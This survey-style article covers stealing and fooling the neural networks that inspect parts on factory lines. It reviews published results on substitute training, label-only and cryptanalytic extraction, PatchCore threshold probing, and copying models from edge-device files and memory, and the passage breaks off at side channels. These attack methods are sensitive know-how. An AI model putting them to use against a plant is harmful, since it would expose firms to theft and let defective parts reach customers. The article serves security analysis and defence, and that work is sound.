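# Model extraction and adversarial attacks on industrial vision systems

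## How factory vision systems work and what an attacker can reach

Industrial machine vision systems use cameras and software to inspect products, guide robots and monitor safety zones on a production line. Older systems apply hand-written rules about edges, distances and brightness. Many newer ones use a neural network trained on pictures of the product. Such a network takes a lot of data and engineering time to build, so attackers have a reason to copy it. They also have a reason to make it misclassify parts, because its output determines which parts go to the customer.

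In model extraction, an attacker builds a working imitation of the network, or recovers its parameters (the numbers set by training), without authorised access to the file that holds them. The deployed network is the target model and the imitation is the substitute model. An attacker can also deceive the model with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make it answer wrongly. The attacker can alter either the image file or the part being inspected. The success of either attack depends heavily on which components of the inspection system the attacker can reach.

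A hypothetical foundry line that photographs 20 castings a minute around the clock takes 28,800 pictures a day. After each picture, the casting either stays on the belt or drops into a reject bin.

### From the lamp to the reject bin

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch uses in series production to inspect fuel injector needles. A servo motor turns each needle through a full circle under an LED bar light, stopping every 20 degrees. At each of the 18 stops, one camera photographs the seat (the sealing end) and another photographs the shaft, producing 36 pictures per needle. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs factory machinery, synchronizes the rotation and the cameras.

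The trigger is a simple electrical signal. On the electronic-waste sorting line in *A.R.I.S* (2026), the PLC triggers three cameras with a 5-volt pulse and also coordinates the conveyor, the sorter and the software that runs the model. Someone who controls that PLC can decide whether and when the cameras fire. The designers looked for cameras that connect by USB or GigE, a standard for carrying industrial images over Ethernet.

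Pictures often go from the camera to an edge device, meaning a smart camera or industrial computer beside the line. The usual reason, according to Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, is that a nearby computer returns results faster than a distant data centre. These devices vary a lot in size. The detector in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi* (2026) runs on a cheap single-board computer with a plug-in accelerator and takes 70 to 90 milliseconds from exposure to display. In *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026) run a heavier model on an industrial computer with a 20-gigabyte graphics card, mounted on the machine, to inspect strips of plastic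 medicine vials in the half-second between image captures.

A plant can instead send its images to a cloud service. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasound images of electronic packages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro over the internet. Each request contained the test image, a written instruction and sometimes a picture of a good part, and Gemini returned a class label with a written reason. Gemini and the other general-purpose models in the study performed too poorly on these factory images for practical use, so the trial is not evidence that plants rely on such services. With this setup, the image leaves the plant, and other paying customers can use the same interface.

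Before the model runs, software usually resizes the picture and may convert it to greyscale. At the Bosch station, the software shrinks the shaft pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, so tampering with the full-size picture affects the model only if it remains after the shrinking.

The system then turns the model's output into a verdict, most simply by applying a threshold to a score. Bosch's engineers went further and translated their existing acceptance standards into ten fixed rules for the seat. These rules discard any detection no larger than 8 by 8 pixels, tolerate flaws up to 28 by 28 pixels in one zone, and reject the needle if any single frame contains more than five tolerable flaws. For the shaft, the system rejects the needle only if at least three of 18 frames are bad.

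In *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components Based on YOLO Object Detection* (2025), a PC handles the imaging and runs the model, and PLCs then drive the clamps, push rods and valves. An intruder who can write to the PLCs can forge a reject signal without having to fool the model.

### Three kinds of model

A classifier gives one label to the whole picture. Bosch uses one to separate straight shafts from bent ones, and it got 99.6% of 795 test pictures right.

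An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model also traces the outline of the flaw, which helps when a person has to re-check the result. Bosch's seat model is a segmentation model, and on single test pictures it found only 37% of the flaws that people had marked. The station still caught every bad needle in its trial, because a flaw hidden by a reflection at one angle may show at the next. To get a bad needle past the station, an attacker would have to hide the flaw in every view where the model would otherwise find it.

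Classifiers and object detectors need pictures of defects to train on, and defects are scarce. Bosch had 27 pictures of one of the eight seat flaws. An anomaly detector avoids this problem by training mainly on good parts and scoring how far a new picture departs from them. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) favors this design partly because the decision depends less on which defects the plant has collected. Ferrari and colleagues trained a network to redraw pictures of good vials. It redraws scratches and burns badly, so the difference between the original and the redrawn picture serves as the anomaly score.

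PatchCore, from *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021), is a nearest-neighbour detector. It uses a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and leaves that network unchanged. For each picture of a good part, the network's middle layers produce a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe one small patch of the picture and its immediate surroundings. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses a version that produces 784 vectors from a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the 200 to 300 good pictures typical of one product give about 200,000.

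Searching all of these vectors for every new part is slow, so PatchCore keeps only a subset. It repeatedly adds the vector farthest from those already kept, to make the subset span the whole range of normal appearance. Roth and colleagues cut the store to 1% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy, and this reduced the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

To score a new picture, PatchCore compares each of its patch vectors p with the stored vectors m:

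score = max over p of ( min over m of ‖p − m‖ )

The method finds the distance from each patch to its nearest stored neighbour and uses the largest of those distances as the score. In an invented example, every patch of a good casting lies within 2 units of a stored patch, so the casting scores at most 2. If a crack across one patch puts its nearest stored neighbour 5 units away, the score is 5, however normal the other 783 patches look. The full method also raises the score when the nearest stored patch is itself unusual. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* instead averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so that a single odd entry in the store counts for less.

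Because the system takes the maximum patch score, an attacker can get a good part rejected by disturbing just one patch, but getting a bad part accepted means bringing every patch that scores above the threshold back under it.

Plants also chain models. In *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026), an object detector crops the pin area from a circuit-board image, and PatchCore inspects the crop. A bad crop can cause a wrong result even if PatchCore works well.

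### Escapes, false rejects and AUROC

An escape is a defective part that the system passes, and a false reject is a good part that it rejects. The escape rate is the share of defective parts that pass, and the false reject rate is the share of good parts that are rejected. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

Escapes usually matter more. Baeuerle and colleagues chose a performance measure that penalises them more heavily than false alarms, on the ground that re-checking a suspicious product is better than delivering a defective one. But false rejects can make a station unusable too. Krishnaraj and Chopade tested theirs on 380 needles, 104 of them bad. When any detection in any view led to rejection, the station caught all 104 and also threw out 159 of the 276 good needles, or 57.6%. With the ten rules in place it still caught all 104, and false rejects fell to 30, or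 10.9%. (Zero misses in 104 is a good result, though by the usual statistical rule of thumb it is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 3%.)

Research papers on anomaly detectors often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can make a detector look better than it would perform in a factory. PatchCore reached 99.1% on MVTec AD, a public benchmark of 15 product and material categories, but still misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images at the threshold that best balanced the errors. Finding that threshold requires labels for the test images, and a plant doesn't have labels for parts it has yet to inspect.

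The vial inspection by Ferrari and colleagues had error rates closer to those in a factory. On a test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products, it had an escape rate of about 3% and a false reject rate of about 5%. If the foundry line had the same rates and one casting in a hundred were bad, about nine bad castings would escape and about 1,500 good ones would be rejected every day, even without an attack.

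### Who can reach what

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. For an inspection model, the parameters matter most, because an attacker who has them can compute how changing each pixel would change the model's output. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and instead submits images and observes the outputs. Each image together with its output is called a query.

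Many real attackers would have partial knowledge of the system. PatchCore relies on a feature network that anyone can download, so an outsider who guesses that a plant uses PatchCore lacks only the stored vectors and the threshold. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) makes the same point about vision systems in general. It also cites an evaluation in which attacks with such partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

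A label-only reply is "pass" or "reject". If the reply includes a score, the attacker can see whether a small change has helped, well before the label flips. Factory software often displays more than a label because people need to understand the result. The chip-inspection tool in *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) shows engineers confidence scores, outlines and class names, and the vial machine shows the operator a heatmap of the suspicious area. Anyone who can read those screens, or the data behind them, can learn more than they would from seeing which items end up in the reject bin.

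| Position | What this person can submit | What comes back | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a cloud service | Any image, for a fee | Labels, scores or text | A free copy |
| Intruder on the plant network | Altered pictures, given write access to the image stream | Passing pictures and results, perhaps with scores | A passed defect, a stopped line, a copy to sell |
| Holder of the device | Any image, in private | The device's full output, plus the parameters if the file is readable | A copy, or a rehearsal for a later attack |
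| Parts supplier | Physical parts | A list of rejected parts | A passed defect |

A cloud customer is the standard example of a black-box attacker and can train a substitute model on the service's replies. The provider can at least log every query.

An intruder on the plant network may be able to alter video between the camera and the model. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes the attacker has broken into an edge device or a video stream. The attacker then erases an object from each frame before the model receives it and fills the gap with plausible background. In a factory, the erased object could be a crack, or a worker standing in a robot's safety zone.

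Maintenance contractors and buyers of second-hand equipment routinely have physical possession of the device. A machine builder that ships its model on every machine also gives every customer the model file in some form. No one logs the queries run on a privately held device, and reading out the file requires no queries.

The parts supplier sees the least of the system. At a station like Bosch's, it would see only the single yes or no produced from 36 pictures and ten rules. But a supplier can choose what to send, so it can ship castings with flaws of graded size and note which ones come back. This is a slow way to probe the threshold, but it requires no break-in and looks like normal business.

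*Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025) suggests that an attacker might want to get a good part flagged as defective, make a robot drop a product, or shut a safety gate and halt the line. It also stresses that the attacker must have access to the data pipeline or the line itself. Raff and colleagues are more sceptical. They think that models for internal use are unlikely targets, that attackers usually have easier ways to the same end, and that someone who wants a model would often do better to build one. The last argument seems weaker for inspection than for most uses of AI. A rival can buy the same cameras and download the same networks, but cannot easily collect pictures of defects that turn up 27 times, and copying a model provides some of the benefit of having those pictures. The argument about easier methods is stronger, since a supplier with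 a bad batch might find it simpler to falsify a certificate than to defeat a camera.

### The record of real incidents

The security literature seems to contain no case of anyone copying or deceiving an inspection model in a working factory, though news archives and incident databases may hold one. Amos warns manufacturers about the danger without naming an incident. NIST's account of real-world evasion attacks covers face recognition, phishing pages and malware.

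Some of those cases involve vision models. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, by people who used masks, deepfakes or pictures of others. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS, reports losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring rather than sophisticated optimisation. Liaghati (2025), in *MITRE ATLAS*, described recent malicious attacks on the computing infrastructure that hosts AI systems, rather than on the models.

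The lack of a documented attack on a factory is weak evidence that factories are safe. If an attacker caused a defective part to pass inspection, it would look like any other escape, and the foundry line would already have about nine of those a day. A plant whose model has been copied still has the original, so it may not notice. Krishnaraj and Chopade withhold the line's cycle time under company rules, and Ferrari and colleagues withhold details of the machine's hardware, so neither firm seems likely to publish a break-in. Few companies are looking for attacks, either. Raff and colleagues cite a sample of 28 companies, of which only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. The main public catalogue, ATLAS, is also small. According to the security company Trend Micro, it had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020, for AI systems of every kind.

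Factory attacks could have happened even though none have been publicly reported. If only one attack in twenty became public, thirteen attacks could occur and there would still be a 51% chance of hearing about none of them (0.95 to the thirteenth power is 0.51). Nobody has measured the true share, which could be higher or lower. The lack of reports probably reflects a real lack of attacks to some extent, since the same people could commit many simpler crimes, but a plant cannot tell from the public record to what extent.

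## Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can submit images and read the results can copy a model without opening its file. The usual method is substitute training, in which the attacker uses the target model to label images and then trains a second network on those labels. Engineers use much the same method, called knowledge distillation, to compress a large network into a small one. A harder method, exact recovery, calculates the target's parameters from its answers. So far it has worked only on networks far smaller than the ones usually used to inspect parts.

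### Training a substitute

Suppose a rival has bought a second-hand smart camera that still runs the foundry line's model. An attack on it could go like this:

1. Gather pictures of castings, or of things that look like castings. They need no labels.
2. Submit a random first batch to the target and store each answer with its image.
3. Train a substitute on those pairs, usually starting from a network that someone has already trained on ImageNet.
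4. Run the substitute on the remaining pictures, submit the ones where its answer is least certain, and train again. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

The fourth step is called active learning. If the substitute already classifies a picture with high confidence, the target will probably return the same label, so the attacker learns very little from the query. Pictures near the substitute's decision boundary (the border between inputs it labels "pass" and those it labels "reject") tend to be more informative.

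Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, used a version that estimates the smallest pixel change that would flip the substitute's label on each unused picture. It shortlists the pictures that need the least change, then thins the shortlist so that the remaining pictures differ from one another, much as PatchCore thins its store of patches. In an invented example with a budget of 10,000 queries, a first batch of 2,000 and eight further rounds, each round would shortlist 2,000 pictures and submit 1,000.

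Cloud services charge for queries, but the price is not much of an obstacle. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that these services charged around a tenth of a cent per image in 2023, so 10,000 queries would cost about $10. The foundry line photographs 10,000 castings in a little over eight hours. An operator may also notice the queries, which a later section discusses.

### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two common ways to score a copy. Accuracy compares the substitute's answers with the truth, and fidelity compares them with the target's answers. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, a target f and a substitute g:

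accuracy = (number of images where g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

fidelity = (number of images where g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

Here is an invented test on ten castings, four of them bad:

| Castings | Truth | Target | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | bad | reject | reject |
| 3 | bad | reject | pass |
| 4 | bad | pass | pass |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | good | pass | pass |
| 9, 10 | good | reject | pass |

The target is right on seven of the ten castings, an accuracy of 70%, and the substitute is right on eight, an accuracy of 80%. The two agree on castings 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the fidelity is 70%. The substitute is more accurate than the target even though they disagree on three castings.

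Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A rival who wants a working inspection model cares about accuracy. A supplier who wants to know which bad castings the customer's station will pass cares about fidelity, specifically on castings like number 4. Someone who wants to use the substitute to design deceptive images also needs it to resemble the target closely.

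### The early attacks

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked online prediction services that returned a confidence value with each answer. Their simplest case was logistic regression, a model that computes the probability p of a class from an input x of d numbers:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = w · x + b

The attacker knows x and p, and wants the d weights in w and the constant b. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for w and b. Decision trees were extracted with a different technique, called path-finding. *Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (2024) lists support vector machines and neural networks among the other models copied by such attacks. *Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that the attacker had to know what type of model the service ran and what form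 its output took.

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) extended substitute training to image classifiers under looser conditions. A reinforcement-learning program chose photographs from outside the target's task, and the attacker submitted them and trained a substitute on the answers. The substitute didn't need the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the target.

Unrelated photographs are a poor replacement for relevant ones when the target returns only a label. Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated earlier attacks on classifiers of CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and birds. In one attack, which used 100,000 queries with unrelated photographs, the copy reached 88% accuracy when the target returned probabilities and 54% when it returned only labels. Every study in their table that compared the two kinds of output found that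 probabilities produced better copies.

### 180 ways to copy each of three classifiers

Earlier studies mostly varied one or two conditions at a time and reached conflicting conclusions. Oliynyk and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets and attacked each in 180 configurations, using only the labels it returned. The configurations combined three substitute architectures, three sources of images, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing images.

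The first target was SimpleNet, a network with about 5 million parameters and 91.8% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million parameters each. One was trained from random parameters and reached 93.6% accuracy, while the other was pretrained on ImageNet and reached 97.1%.

The attacker's images made a large difference. The table gives the fidelity of one substitute, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, against the ResNet-34 that started from random parameters. The attacker chose the images at random.

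| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

In the first column, the attacker has images from the collection used to train the target. CINIC-10 is a different collection with the same ten classes, and is probably closer to what a real attacker could assemble. A thousand images from the target's training collection did better than 45,000 generated ones.

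The target's accuracy also seemed to matter. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 images and the target's architecture, fidelity at 45,000 queries was 90.6% for SimpleNet, 93.5% for the weaker ResNet-34 and 96.8% for the stronger one. Targets that make fewer mistakes are easier to copy because substitutes reproduce correct answers much more reliably than wrong ones. The copy of the weaker ResNet-34 matched 98% of the target's correct answers but only 21% of its wrong ones. For the other two targets, the copies matched 44% and 51% of the wrong answers.

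A substitute's fidelity can slightly exceed the target's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues describe that accuracy as a limit. One of their ResNet-34 substitutes agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of images, while SimpleNet's accuracy was 91.76%. In some attacks with generated images, fidelity was also lower against more accurate targets. A SimpleNet substitute reached 68% fidelity against each of the two less accurate targets and 51% against the most accurate one. With only three targets, one of them pretrained, it is hard to separate the effect of a target's accuracy from the effect of how it was trained.

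A copy can also outperform the original. The ResNet-34 substitute for the weaker ResNet-34 target classified 96.7% of the test images correctly, compared with the target's 93.6%. The substitute was pretrained on ImageNet and the target wasn't, which probably explains most of the gain.

Matching the target's architecture mattered less than many earlier papers had assumed. Against the same target at 45,000 queries, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes were within 0.1 points of each other. At 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 was ahead by almost four points, even though the target was a ResNet-34. The SimpleNet substitute did much worse at 1,000 queries, with 51% fidelity, but it was the only substitute without pretraining, so its poor result may be due more to that than to its architecture.

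Active learning, which uses the substitute model to choose the images to submit, helped only moderately. With generated images and a ResNet-18 substitute, it added three to five points of fidelity at 10,000 queries. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries it sometimes made the copy slightly worse, perhaps because the early substitute was too inaccurate to guide the selection.

### Copying with generated images

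Surveys such as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) distinguish data-based extraction, where the attacker has real images, from data-free extraction, where the attacker has none. Many data-free attacks train an image generator during the attack, adjusting it to produce the inputs whose answers will help the substitute most. The generator starts by producing noise, so these attacks need many queries. Two earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers used 8 million queries each and reached 85% and 88% accuracy, while another used 20 million and reached 79%. The foundry line would need about nine months to photograph 8 million castings.

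Oliynyk and colleagues instead used Stable Diffusion, a ready-made model that turns text into pictures. They gave it short prompts such as "car photo", plus a list of faults to avoid. Some classes took trial and error. "Airplane" always produced the same type of aircraft in flight, so they switched to "plane". For birds, they listed about thirty kinds, from cassowary to nuthatch. With active learning and 10,000 queries, the substitute reached 78.6% fidelity and 78.5% accuracy against the weaker ResNet-34. The attacks that used 8 million queries, 800 times as many, still made more accurate copies.

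This "data-free" attack still depended on data. The attacker had no photographs but used Stable Diffusion, which its developers had trained on a vast number of them, and birds and trucks are common subjects. The attacker also had to know the names of the target's classes.

An attacker who relies on generated images may also misjudge how closely the copy matches its target. One ResNet-18 substitute agreed with its target on 92.9% of further generated images but on only 77.3% of real photographs. With CINIC-10 images, by contrast, the copies were better than the attacker's own tests suggested.

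### Object detectors

Object detectors are harder to copy than classifiers because the substitute has to learn where objects are as well as what they are. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on detectors for everyday photographs and for street scenes. The attacker had a related public dataset for each task and could make up to 10,000 queries. The target returned boxes, class names and confidence scores, which reveal more than the output of a label-only classifier.

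The attack spends 6,000 queries on images chosen by active learning. For each object the substitute detects, it computes a class uncertainty:

class uncertainty = c × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))²

Here c is the confidence that the box contains any object, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If c is 1 and the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.81. If they are 0.9 and 0.05, it is about 0.02. The method multiplies this result by a measure of how much the substitute's candidate boxes for the same object disagree about its position, then adds up the products over the image. The attack uses the remaining 4,000 queries on pictures from web searches for classes that are scarce in the attacker's collection. It also tries to correct bad answers from the target, for example by adding objects that the target missed but the substitute detects consistently at several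 image sizes.

Li and colleagues measured success with mAP@50, a standard detection score from 0 to 1 that counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. In the street scenes, a YOLOv5 target scored 0.719 and its copy 0.579, or 81% of the target's score. The abstract gives the overall result as more than 70%, but the twelve main results range from 65% to 85%, and five are below 70%. The 85% came from copying the weakest street-scene target, so that copy was less accurate than the copy of YOLOv5.

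These percentages compare accuracy, and say nothing directly about fidelity. A copy could reach 80% of the target's score while making quite different mistakes.

In the attack on the street-scene YOLOv5, querying the target with randomly chosen images was enough for the copy to reach 70% of the target's score. The full method raised this to 80%. With up to 25,000 queries, the copy reached at most about 86%.

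Later work on copying object detectors is hard to find. *Bounding-box Watermarking* (2024) describes the same procedure of querying, collecting boxes and training, but as the threat its watermark is meant to address. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) report in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that research outside image classification is scattered. Of the 97 papers they found on copying a model's behaviour, 47 concerned image classifiers.

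### Recovering the parameters exactly

Exact recovery treats the network as a cipher and its parameters as the key. It relies on ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs is linear in pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

The network f(x) = 3 · max(0, 2x − 4) has a single neuron. Its output is zero until x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who tries enough values of x can find the kink and measure the slope. But 6 · max(0, x − 2) gives the same output for every x, so the attacker can't determine from queries which version the owner stored. An "exact" copy can therefore differ from the original in ways that don't affect its outputs.

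With a real network, the attacker searches for an input x that sits on a kink and then compares outputs a small step δ to either side:

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

The change in the output's slope along a step δ is zero where the output is linear. At the kink of a first-layer neuron with weights w, it is proportional to the absolute value of w · δ. Steps in enough directions reveal w up to its scale and sign. The attacker determines the sign separately, then uses the recovered layer to attack the next one. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can't measure the slopes and has to follow the boundary between two labels, looking for bends where a neuron switches on or off.

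Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this line of attack for networks of any depth in 2020. It has advanced quickly since, but under restrictive conditions. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, recovered trained networks from labels alone and listed what they had assumed:

- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker can submit any numbers at all as input, and isn't limited to valid pictures.
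- The target computes with high precision.
- Every layer is fully connected, with ReLU between layers.

The target networks classified small greyscale pictures of digits or clothing. Each had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, or roughly 14,000 parameters, compared with 21 million in a ResNet-34. The recovered networks agreed with the targets on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the result is weak evidence that they would agree on real pictures.

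Other work has relaxed some of the conditions. Most vision models use convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image, and many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, attacked such networks using their raw numerical outputs. From the largest network, a modern form of the 1998 digit reader LeNet-5, they recovered all of the convolutional layers and 93% of the weights in the next layer, with about 166 million queries. If a device took 80 milliseconds per picture, about the speed of the conveyor-belt detector in the previous section, those queries would take five months.

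In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed the need to know the network's architecture in advance. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image, so the recovered weights are zero everywhere else, and the pattern of zeros reveals the filter's size and spacing. They recovered the architecture of every small network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels. A month earlier, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) had described label-only attacks on max-pooling networks as an open problem.

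Deep networks are still difficult to copy. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a neuron that is almost always on rarely produces a kink, and finding one can become exponentially harder in deeper layers. Classifiers of natural colour images are also difficult to copy. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partial recovery with substitute training on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their copies agreed with the targets on only 56% and 58% of images, even though the attack could read gradients and internal values that an outsider wouldn't have. They also stress that high agreement doesn't prove that the parameters were recovered, since quite different parameters can give the same labels.

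An inspection station would fail to meet several of these conditions. Cameras usually deliver whole-number brightness values, software resizes the picture, and many edge devices compute at reduced precision. Recovering a full-size inspection model exactly from its answers looks infeasible for now, although the field has moved fast enough in 2026 that this could change.

### What carries over to inspection

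No one seems to have published an extraction test on an anomaly detector or on pictures of industrial defects. Li and colleagues mention industrial inspection as a use of object detectors, but their experiments used everyday photographs and street scenes. Any estimate of how easily someone could copy an inspection model is therefore an untested inference.

Some features of inspection should help the attacker. The pictures vary much less than those in CIFAR-10, since they show the same part under the same lamp, so a substitute may need fewer examples. Sample parts are often on sale, and many plants build on the same public networks. In the attacks on the pretrained ResNet-34, a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.7% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while SimpleNet without pretraining reached 48.2%. The two substitutes also differed in architecture, but starting from a good public network probably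 matters a lot when queries are few.

If a plant keeps the public network unchanged and trains only a final pass-or-reject layer, the old attack on logistic regression could apply to that layer. A ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its final layer, so 513 suitable queries with unrounded scores would be enough to solve for the layer's 512 weights and one bias. The attacker must know the public network and the exact image processing, and the attack fails if the plant has retrained the whole network.

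Anomaly detectors of the PatchCore type may be even easier to copy, because the attacker could build most of the copy without any queries. An attacker could buy 300 good castings, photograph them and use the same public network to fill a store of patches. If the copy ranked castings in the same order as the original, the attacker could find the original's threshold among 300 ranked castings with about nine queries, by repeatedly halving the range. In practice the rankings would differ, because the attacker's lamp, camera and castings would differ from the plant's. A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure how much the rankings differ.

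The scarcity of defects makes it harder for an attacker to collect useful images. Li and colleagues found extra pictures of rare street objects through web searches, but such searches are unlikely to turn up cracks in one company's castings. An image generator trained on many pictures of birds may have been trained on few of such cracks. Unrelated photographs won't help much against an object detector, which typically returns no boxes for images outside its domain.

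The scarcity of defects also makes a bad copy look good. Suppose again that one casting in a hundred is bad, and that the foundry's model has an escape rate of 3% and a false reject rate of 5%, so it rejects about 6% of all castings. A copy that passes every casting would never find a defect, but it would have 99% accuracy and 94% fidelity on ordinary production pictures. Anyone who tests how well an inspection model resists copying should report fidelity separately for good parts, defects that the target catches, and defects that it misses.

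The supplier with bad castings has most to gain from the last group, but it also has the fewest examples to learn from. About 100 of 10,000 production pictures would show bad castings, and the target would pass about three of them. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that substitutes copy mistakes poorly even with far more examples. So it seems easier to steal a useful inspection model than to learn exactly which defects it misses, though a supplier might need only a rough idea of the smallest flaw that triggers a reject.

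How much suitable data an attacker can get depends on their position. A cloud customer or the owner of a second-hand camera has to supply every picture. An intruder who can read the pictures and results passing over the plant network doesn't need to submit anything, and could collect 28,800 labelled examples a day from the foundry line, including about 288 pictures of real defects.

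## Copying a model from the device that runs it

Every attack in the previous section uses the target's answers to queries, so an operator who records queries has some chance of noticing it. An edge device gives attackers other ways to copy the model, because it must hold the whole model to run it, and repairers, second-hand buyers and a machine builder's customers may all have physical access to the device. *BarraCUDA* (2023), a study of leaks from small graphics processors, lists smart cameras among the products that put trained models within an attacker's physical reach.

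Limiting the number of queries does not protect against these attacks. Copying the model file requires no queries, and someone who studies the chip while it runs can make millions of them on a private test bench.

### The stored file

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy the file that holds the network's architecture and weights. For a PatchCore detector, the file to steal is the store of patch vectors, which may be only a few megabytes. For example, 2,000 vectors of 1,000 four-byte numbers each take up 8 megabytes.

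A stolen file gives the attacker an exact copy of the model, including its mistakes, which substitute training reproduces poorly. A supplier with the file, the threshold and the same image processing could photograph its bad castings under a similar lamp and get a good idea of which ones the customer's station would pass.

The best evidence on the theft of model files comes from phones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 attacks and 44 defences published between 2019 and 2025. One of the studies examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. In another, a tool called DeMistify extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Encryption and scrambled code didn't prevent this, because the tool also found and reused the parts of each app that load and run the model.

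These figures probably overstate the risk to a factory. Anyone can download a phone app, but the model file on an industrial camera usually sits behind a login or inside a sealed housing. Nobody seems to have counted how many industrial cameras store their models unprotected.

Manufacturers often compile a model into a compact form for a particular chip. This removes what an attacker needs to calculate how each pixel affects the answer, but it gives little protection. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 compiled phone models back into a form that allows those calculations. White-box attacks that used the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks.

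### The model in memory

Encrypting the model file protects it only until the device loads it. The processor can't multiply by an encrypted weight, so on most devices the software decrypts the model into working memory at start-up. An intruder with full control of the operating system can read it there. A debug port, the connector that engineers use to look inside a chip during development, can give similar access if the manufacturer left it enabled.

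Attackers with physical access can also target the memory chips, which keep some of their contents for a short time after the power goes off. Many Arm processors have an isolated area called TrustZone for sensitive work, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that it doesn't encrypt main memory. GuardiaNN, one of the defences they cover, keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts pieces of it only inside the processor.

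Reading a model from memory gives the same exact copy as reading it from an unencrypted file, but it requires more skill and a running device. In the study of 200,000 apps, methods that took models from memory or through side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

### What the chip gives off

A side channel is information that leaks from a device's power use, radio emissions or timing. The attacker records the leak while the chip processes a picture, and each recording is called a trace. Encrypted storage doesn't stop this, because the chip has to compute with the decrypted weights.

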